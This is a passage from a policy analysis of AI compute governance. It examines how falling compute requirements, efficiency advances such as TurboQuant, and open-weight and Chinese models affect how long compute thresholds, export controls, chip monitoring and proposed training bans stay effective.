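But the assumption that both developers' algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year conflicts with the findings on scale. If the small developer's algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.9 a year, as the small-scale evidence suggests, then under the same equations it still catches up, but later. The largest gap is about 1.5 times as wide, and once the gap begins to close, it eventually takes about 40% longer to halve.

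A more serious problem is that prediction error may not be the right measure. The formula describes models that learn to imitate human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may let a leader's models learn skills that are not in that text. They also acknowledge that a tiny difference in error might still decide a contest between models.

Their evidence from real models is also mixed. Among models that cost users $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the best have come close to the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap with the best models seemed constant or growing.

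Models in that price range may get much of their quality from distillation, which depends on someone else's large training run. A person who only wants to run a capable model does not need to train one. Under those assumptions, the size of model that a fixed budget can run grows about ninefold a year, which closes the gap much sooner than training from scratch would.

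## Have efficiency breakthroughs made compute less scarce?

Spending on AI hardware kept rising after each of three sell-offs in chip and memory shares between January 2025 and July 2026. Investors sold after news of a more efficient method or a cheaper rival, expecting AI developers to buy fewer chips if they needed less compute each year for the same capability.

### DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model

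In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it described as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1, depending on the task. R1 could run on less advanced chips. Nolan (2025) reported in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia's AI dominance* that investors seemed to be questioning the demand for Nvidia's best chips.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion of market value, the most any company had lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The Philadelphia index of chip companies fell 9.2%, its biggest drop since March 2020, The Kashmir Monitor reported.

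The assumption that AI needs many advanced chips still holds. The world's largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. By November 2026 the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had the equivalent of more than 1.1 million. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

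DeepSeek itself plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). Nvidia had suggested one reason on the day of the crash, when it called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means getting better answers by using more compute on each question. A model that is cheap for its quality can therefore still use a lot of chips.

### Compressing a model's working memory

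TurboQuant, from researchers at Google and two universities, shrinks the memory a language model needs while running. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier tokens each time, the model stores two lists of numbers for each one, a key and a value. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and limits how many people one chip can serve at once.

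The cache normally uses 16 bits for each number. Quantization rounds the numbers to fit into fewer bits, but a few unusually large numbers make this difficult. With three bits, for example, each number must round to one of eight levels. If a list contains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 8, and the levels are spaced evenly from −8 to 8, they are about 2.3 apart, so the three small numbers all round to the same level. Most older methods store separate scaling constants for each small block of numbers, which can add one or two bits per number.

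TurboQuant avoids the constants in two steps:

1. It applies a random rotation to each list, which spreads the size of any large number across all the positions. After the rotation, the numbers follow a known, nearly bell-shaped distribution whatever the original data looked like. Engineers can therefore work out the best levels once, in advance.
2. It spends one bit per number on a coded record of the rounding error. Rounding skews the similarity scores that the model calculates from its keys, and this record removes the skew on average.

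With b bits per number, the first step's average squared error is at most 2.7 × 4^(−b) for a list of unit length. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) also proved in *TurboQuant* that no method can guarantee an error below 4^(−b) for every possible list. Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter, so better rounding of one list at a time could save only about 0.7 more bits per number. Larger savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as the patterns across successive tokens that *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) tries to exploit.

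Zandieh and colleagues tested their method on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The compression figures below follow from the number of bits.

| Method | Bits per number | Compression | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 16 | none | 50.06 |
| KIVI | 5 | 3.2 times | 50.16 |
| KIVI | 3 | 5.3 times | 48.50 |
| PolarQuant | 3.9 | 4.1 times | 49.78 |
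| TurboQuant | 3.5 | 4.6 times | 50.06 |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 | 6.4 times | 49.44 |

In Google's blog post *TurboQuant*, Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) gave a higher headline figure, writing that the method shrinks the cache at least sixfold with no loss of accuracy on a test of finding one fact in a long text. They also wrote that it needs just 3 bits, a 5.3-fold compression from 16. On the LongBench test, compression of more than sixfold came with a small loss of accuracy.

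TurboQuant improved on earlier public methods by much less than sixfold. KIVI, from 2024, already compressed the cache 3.2 times without loss. TurboQuant compresses it 4.6 times without loss, about 1.4 times as much.

### Eleven months from paper to sell-off

In April 2025, Zandieh and colleagues published a paper containing the method, the proofs and a reported compression of more than five times. Memory shares fell eleven months later, within hours of the blog post of 24 March 2026. The Next Web's *Google's new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026) reported that Micron fell 3%, Western Digital 4.7% and SanDisk 5.7%. Quartz reported that Samsung fell nearly 5%, SK Hynix 6% and Kioxia almost 6%.

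The post added a few benchmarks to what was already public, but it appeared on Google's own website and included a simple number. Until then, few investors had noticed TurboQuant. They also sold somewhat indiscriminately. SanDisk and Kioxia make flash storage, where models mostly don't keep their working memory, yet their shares fell as much as those of companies that make working memory.

The method threatened the assumption that AI would need ever more memory. Andrew Rocha, an analyst at Wells Fargo, said wide adoption of it would quickly raise the question of how much capacity the industry needs. Another analyst, Ben Barringer, called it "evolutionary, not revolutionary". It does not help with training, and in March nobody had deployed it widely.

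Memory then became much scarcer. Revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Manufacturers are adding to the shortage by restricting shipments. Industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters (Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026)). The research firm TrendForce expects prices to keep rising in 2027, though by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half (EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026)).

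These prices show that TurboQuant did not end the shortage, but we can't tell from them how much memory it saved. The fastest growth was in ordinary DRAM, which AI agents use heavily because much of their work runs on general-purpose servers. But the cache usually sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a faster kind mounted beside the AI chip. HBM sales nearly doubled, yet HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell.

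### Kimi K3 and the price of American models

On 17 July 2026 shares fell again after the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. It ranked first on a leaderboard for coding web pages, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Fortune (2026) reported that investors saw K3 as undermining the belief that American companies could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones on compute. The chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite a 77% jump in quarterly operating profit, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down 1.2% that afternoon, compared with 17% after DeepSeek's release.

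K3 was one of several causes. The Next Web also listed weak results from Netflix, the war in Iran and fears about interest rates. Most chip shares were still up for the year at the end of the month, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026).

K3 was also an odd reason to sell chip shares, because running it requires a rack of expensive hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. A free model of this size does more to lower the price American companies can charge than to lower the number of chips the world needs.

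### The rebound effect

Cheaper compute can raise or lower total spending on compute, depending on how strongly use responds to price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, use is proportional to price^(−ε), so spending, which is price multiplied by use, is proportional to price^(1−ε). When the price of compute falls to one-sixth, spending changes by a factor of 6^(ε−1).

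| Elasticity | Use of compute | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 0.4 times |
| 1 | 6 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 14.7 times | 2.4 times |

Use rises in every row, which is the rebound effect, but spending rises only when the elasticity is above 1. Builders of fibre networks hoped for such a rebound after 2000, but traffic grew too slowly to save them.

The calculation is harder for TurboQuant because it saves only memory. Suppose the cache takes up half of a data centre's memory, and memory is 47% of the cost of providing the service. Compressing the cache sixfold removes 42% of the memory and cuts the total cost by about 20%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers would use 39% more of the service, and total spending would rise by a little over 10%. The data centre would still need 19% less memory.

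So the investors who sold memory shares had a reasonable argument, even if demand for AI responds strongly to price. Their argument weakens if a smaller cache also lets each chip serve more people, because the cost then falls further and use rises more. Either way, a one-off saving of 19% is small compared with the growth in demand from other causes.

That growth also makes the elasticity hard to measure. Spending rose after all three shocks, which is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't prove one. Models were also improving and companies were racing one another, so spending might have risen as much, or more, without the efficiency gains.

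### What the largest buyers spend

TrendForce forecasts in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that the major cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It also expects memory's share of that spending to rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on memory will more than double in 2027 while spending on everything else falls by about 9%. Much of the increase will go to higher memory prices, so spending will grow faster than computing power.

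Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. More than half of its expenses over the first nine months of the year went on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If that share held in the third quarter, it spent roughly $9 billion or more on them that quarter. This spending included $5 billion of compute under short-term agreements, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term deals, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

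This premium is better evidence of scarcity than the total. In a glut, companies buying at short notice would expect to pay less than those tied to old contracts.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, half of it due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. Like building a gas terminal or a pier, this is a commitment that depends on an assumption, here that compute will stay worth its contracted price. If efficiency improved faster than demand grew, Anthropic would still have to pay, as Total and Chevron did for their unused share of an import terminal.

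### Access and performance

Total spending doesn't show who gains from efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. More developers can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model with the compute it has (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability now takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that this requirement falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for the rate. Three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. The first can have the capability today, the second in a year and the third in two years. By then the first developer's 10^26 FLOP achieves what 10^28 would have at the start, and the other two still have 10 and 100 times less compute than the first.

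A given capability can therefore become cheap while compute stays scarce at the frontier. That scarcity depends on large developers finding new capabilities worth paying for, which diminishing returns could eventually prevent.

By the same reasoning, if the leader uses R times as much training compute as a follower, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, the follower reaches the leader's present capability after roughly ln R / ln a years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about one year if a is 10 and about two years if a is 3.

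### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are a natural test, because once one matches an earlier frontier model, anyone with enough hardware can run a model that capable. They lag the frontier by a short time.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Length of software tasks, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
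| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. The third comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the fourth from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All four figures compare released models, so they leave out any stronger models that leading companies haven't released.

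Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is doubtful, since some of their rapid improvement probably comes from distilling closed models.

Access is spreading quickly, then. The performance effect is visible too, because the closed models have kept moving and the lag has not vanished.

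### China's compute gap

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have far less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, less than half the capacity of the world's largest data centre in June 2025.

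Given China's sevenfold compute disadvantage, the lag formula implies that Chinese models should be about ten months behind if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and about 22 months behind if it falls threefold. The measured lags are shorter, at three to seven months. To explain even a lag of six and a half months by itself, the compute requirement would have to fall at least 38-fold a year.

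National shares are a crude proxy for the compute one company uses in one training run. Chinese companies may also devote a larger share of their chips to training because they have fewer paying customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Distillation and tuning to benchmarks could explain much of the rest.

Smuggling has also narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

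Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. It projects that by then Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about a hundredfold.

HBM is what Huawei lacks most, so TurboQuant, which saves it, should be worth more to Chinese companies than to American ones. DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 Huawei chips for inference, the only stage where TurboQuant helps.

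## How robust are compute-based strategies, given the record?

Developers still pay a premium for compute, but the amount needed for any fixed capability keeps falling. For most compute-based safety strategies, the falling requirement matters more than the premium, because they aim to prevent or supervise particular dangerous capabilities, wherever the frontier is.

### Which history applies

Legal thresholds for training compute resemble the plans behind New York's piers and the gas terminals. Lawmakers expect powerful AI to need a lot of compute, but they do nothing to keep compute scarce. Commercial plans of that kind had an estimated 4% to 28% chance of breaking within 15 years.

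Chip export controls, MIRI's ban on large training runs and Plan A* are closer to the nitrate blockade and the supercomputer limits, because they withhold an input from people who want it. The three older controls lost most of their force within about 15 years, which is a reason to expect these compute-based strategies to do worse than the commercial range.

Both histories probably make compute limits look safer than they are. They describe how often an unexpected advance breaks a plan, but in AI the advance is already under way. Even at the cautious estimate of a threefold drop each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 14-million-fold in 15 years. Matching a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then take one H100 chip about ten hours. If anything like that trend continues, a fixed compute limit will fail well within 15 years.

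AI also differs from the older cases because the advances are not quiet. MIRI, Epoch AI and researchers at MIT publish estimates of the erosion, so planners can track it from year to year.

Something that nobody counts could still undermine compute-based strategies. For example, *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing thresholds all apply to training compute. None imposes duties based on the compute used for inference, the running of a finished model, although extra compute at that stage can make a model more capable.

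### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous model needs N FLOP to train today, and the smallest amount of compute that inspectors can reliably monitor is M. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, it is N/a^t after t years. The limit stops working when the requirement reaches M, so

years = log(N/M) / log(a)

MIRI's proposal would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored. One such cluster could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at full speed. If a dangerous model needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is a thousandth of the compute required.

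| Yearly fall in compute needed | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (small-scale tests) | 9.8 years | 14.7 years | 19.6 years |
| 3 times (the usual policy figure) | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 16 times (MIRI's median) | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times (MIRI's weighted mean) | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

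How long a limit lasts depends on the logarithm of the gap, so better monitoring adds little time. If inspectors learned to monitor clusters a tenth of the size, they would gain 2.1 years at threefold yearly progress and ten months at sixteenfold. Slowing progress does more, since cutting the yearly factor from 3 to 1.7 would roughly double how long any limit lasts, whatever the gap. This is a strong argument for restricting research as well as chips, as MIRI wants.

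The formula leaves out several things that would shorten these times. If a rule counts chips instead of FLOP, better chips raise the amount of compute that escapes monitoring. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, 6.3 years becomes 4.8. Someone who starts from an open-weight model also skips much of the training, so N is smaller for them. N is also a guess, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. If the guess is ten times too high, the limit expires 2.1 years sooner at threefold annual progress.

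Other omissions would lengthen the times. A tight cap may slow research. If it halved the logarithm of the yearly factor, as halving compute growth eventually does in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, 6.3 years would become 12.6. Barnett's finding that many innovations needed few chips suggests a smaller effect. Society may also learn to cope with a capability that is dangerous today, which would raise N.

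Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, and points out that this is about as long as a few firms can be expected to go on dominating chip manufacturing. If progress were threefold a year, a limit that relied on a thousandfold gap would fail after 6.3 years, at about the time the meters became widespread and possibly before. If progress were sixteenfold a year, the meters would arrive years too late.

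### Breaks that the formula does not capture

The formula assumes steady progress from a known starting point. The table sorts Barnett's 15 ways of losing the option to restrain AI by how hard he thinks each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer running replace large training runs; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI that can survive without human help |
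| Difficult to reverse | governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; training spreads over distant sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts away from the United States and China |
| Reversible | chip monitoring stops being trustworthy; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection; states fail to enforce the rules |

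Governments can't make researchers forget a method, but they could, with great effort, collect chips that have spread. Most of the reversible items are political choices. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, based more on argument than data, but the ordering is plausible. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, which is why he favors acting early.

Of the advances that could undermine compute-based strategies, training across distant sites has the best data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips, often over the Internet, without central control. Both benefit from recent methods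 that let each group of chips work alone for longer before sharing its results, which can cut communication by a factor of up to 500.

Distributed training by large companies is a modest problem for regulators because each site is still large. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

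Decentralised training is a bigger threat to the assumption that outsiders can see and count compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest Internet-based runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training runs. If both trends held, Internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years.

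Epoch AI doubts that the trend will hold for that long, because contributors would have to supply an enormous number of chips. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Extrapolating from small tests, Epoch AI also estimates that a run split among 10,000 groups of chips would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one.

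Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training runs are unlikely to match the frontier this decade, but a safety rule based on a compute threshold can fail long before they reach it. A run on the scale of Folding@home would use twice as much compute as the European threshold. The largest decentralised run on Epoch AI's list had already reached 60% of the level that MIRI wants to ban. At 20-fold growth a year, the largest run would have passed that level within about two months.

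Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how people can use compute without reducing how much they need. Leading companies can also adopt any method that works well. They therefore expect export controls to remain relevant, though they admit that nobody has precisely estimated how much compute consumer chips could supply.

A new way of making chips would threaten the assumption that production stays concentrated. Barnett calls this speculative and unlikely to happen soon, since new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Chips that companies have already sold are a more immediate concern. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. For a government trying to rule out a secret training run, the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if they are a tiny share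 of the total.

### Gains outside the model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, examine improvements that don't require a better underlying model. One source is running a model for longer. A new technique let a small open-weight model from the Qwen family use more compute on each answer, which allowed it to match larger reasoning models, such as a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

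Tools are another source of improvement. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system based on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw. Restricted data can also help. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. A gain of that size would by itself close the gap in the worked example, but only the few organisations that hold such data could achieve it.

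Training compute thresholds don't measure any of these gains, and developers who test a model before release can't anticipate everything users will add to it. Goemans and colleagues want better measures of such gains, so a quiet advance of this kind may be the most likely to surprise regulators.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a defence of thresholds, argues that improvements after training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations, partly because some of them work better on larger models. It suggests that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower to allow for these improvements. The paper predates reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024 and made the compute used to run models much more valuable. Even so, the model in the DeepSeek comparison overtook a close rival, a much smaller gain than skipping generations. Barnett adds that running models at a dangerous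 scale may require large clusters that inspectors would already be monitoring.

An entirely new training method is the most speculative way a compute-based strategy could fail. The transformer is the best precedent, because small tests showed only a fraction of the advantage it seems to have at large scale. A successor could look equally modest when its inventors publish it. A cap on large training runs could delay the tests that would show its value, leaving it as easy to ignore as slickwater fracturing was in 1997.

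### Can a threshold keep up?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds in their present form are likely to fail. Small models often beat much larger ones, as when Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Researchers also can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Known scaling laws predict how well a model continues a text, but not whether it can help someone build a weapon. Hooker notes that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number.

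Hooker accepts that fixed limits work when what they measure is stable, as with birth weight or blood alcohol. The relationship between compute and capability shifts every year, so Hooker proposes a limit that moves with it. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. The European Union defines its poverty line similarly, as 60% of median income.

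A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators can adjust them. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect algorithmic improvements and better hardware. But *Training Compute Thresholds* acknowledges that as algorithms improve, regulators have reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Lowering it keeps the same capability covered, but also covers many more developers, including universities and start-ups, which is a reason to raise it.

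If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^23 within two years to keep covering that capability. Sixteen H100s could pass that lower threshold in about ten weeks. Regulators could instead keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest current model. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the rule would gradually stop covering capabilities that had justified it.

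Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds more simply, by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. This is less true now that GPT-5 has roughly matched Grok 4 with far less training compute. A threshold can still be a useful first filter if both models are above it. Hooker's objection is much stronger against rules that treat everything below the threshold as safe, as MIRI's ban mostly does.

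Some defenders accept that compute limits are temporary. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim says the limits provide some extra years. Better algorithms also help the largest developers, he suggests, so governments and big companies should still have stronger systems than criminals and could use them for defence. He presents this as a possible future and says many questions about it remain open.

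The strength of that reply depends on the kind of danger. A defender with better AI may be able to find and repair software flaws before an attacker uses them. It is harder to see how a better model would stop an engineered virus after its release. If a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the frontier's lead gives little protection and the lasting-time formula matters most.

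The value of a few years' delay also depends on how governments use it. The older controls delayed rivals by a few months to about 15 years, and the formula gives two to six years for most of the middle cases. Two to six years could be enough to set up testing or negotiate an agreement, but probably not to put meters on most of the world's chips.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

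A cap on compute might also speed up the progress that makes it obsolete. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute have to look for methods that need less, and some of those methods may also work on larger machines. If a cap raised the yearly gain in efficiency from 3 times to 5 times, a thousandfold gap would close in 4.3 years instead of 6.3.

The opposing argument is that companies with plenty of chips already want efficient methods, because these methods let them train stronger models. This is close to Salter's objection to induced innovation.

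The evidence from China is ambiguous. Chinese models could be only slightly behind American ones because export controls spurred innovation, or because Chinese developers distilled American models. As with supercomputers, much of the innovation would probably have happened without export controls, because the commercial reward for cheaper AI is large everywhere.

A worldwide ban on large training runs would be a harder case than export controls, which leave American companies free to scale up. Under a ban, every developer would have to look for gains at small scale, so induced innovation could be much stronger. This is another reason why a ban needs limits on research.

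### The overhang argument

Another objection is that a pause leads to a sudden jump later, called an overhang. If a rule caps training runs while companies keep buying chips, they can use all of those chips when the rule ends. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a two-year cap followed by a complete catch-up would mean a 25-fold increase in one step. Safety researchers would have no chance to study the models in between.

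The jump would probably be smaller than that. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next, so a developer that has skipped two years of them would use the extra compute less well. Companies that expect a long cap may also buy fewer chips. An overhang matters only if the cap ends suddenly or someone breaks it, so governments could reduce the danger by raising the cap in steps. Restricting chip production instead of training would avoid storing up hardware, though unused algorithms could still accumulate.

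Plan A is the most exposed to this objection, because it keeps adding compute while holding back software. Forethought points out that over time more companies and countries would gain enough compute for a dangerous race, so more parties could break the deal. Each would also have a reason to break it first if it feared that another was about to.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought gives two extremes. If a rapid race to superintelligence is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster adds little risk. But if the risk is 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented such a race, the stored compute could create the danger the plan is meant to avoid. So people who agree on every figure for chips and algorithms can still disagree about a pause.

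### Preparing for the limits to fail

Some proposed responses would make the assumptions hold for longer, which RAND's planners would call shaping. Barnett recommends location tracking on new chips, controls on chip-making equipment, and selling small buyers access to cloud computing instead of chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should focus more on chip memory and the equipment that connects chips.

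Hedging means preparing for a time when compute no longer separates dangerous developers from harmless ones. Goemans and colleagues propose adding rules for AI providers, the systems built on their models, AI agents, and cloud services, and making society more resilient so that AI-assisted attacks do less harm. They concede that the rules face legal and technical obstacles, some of which may be insurmountable. But resilience would still help if every compute limit failed, and governments can start on it before they know which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

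The signposts in the table are suggestions, and their cut-offs are illustrative. A government would need to decide in advance how to respond to each one, because if progress were sixteenfold per year, a one-year delay could use up 40% of the time that a thousandfold gap provides.

| Strategy | Weakest assumption | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal thresholds | dangerous models need more compute than the threshold | a model below 10^25 FLOP matches one above it on tests of dangerous capabilities | power to designate smaller models; duties on companies as well as models |
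| US chip export controls | having more advanced chips secures a lead in capability | Chinese models stay within three months of the frontier for a year | use the lead to negotiate and build defences |
| Monitoring built into chips | meters reach most chips before small clusters become dangerous | no meter has passed independent security tests by 2028 | adapt the counters chips already have; keep chips in large data centres |
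| MIRI's ban on large training runs | unmonitored chips cannot produce a dangerous model | decentralised runs regularly exceed 10^24 FLOP | a lower limit on cluster size or memory; early limits on research |
| Plan A | the deal will hold while compute accumulates | either government restricts inspections or delays agreed ones | build up compute more slowly; agree in advance how to end the deal |
| Plan A* | better algorithms require large experiments | most widely adopted new methods come from teams with eight chips or fewer | review of the most sensitive research before publication |
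| Amodei's proposals and the bills before Congress | regulators know which developers matter | an uncovered developer matches a covered one on capability tests | decide coverage by tested capability as well as compute |
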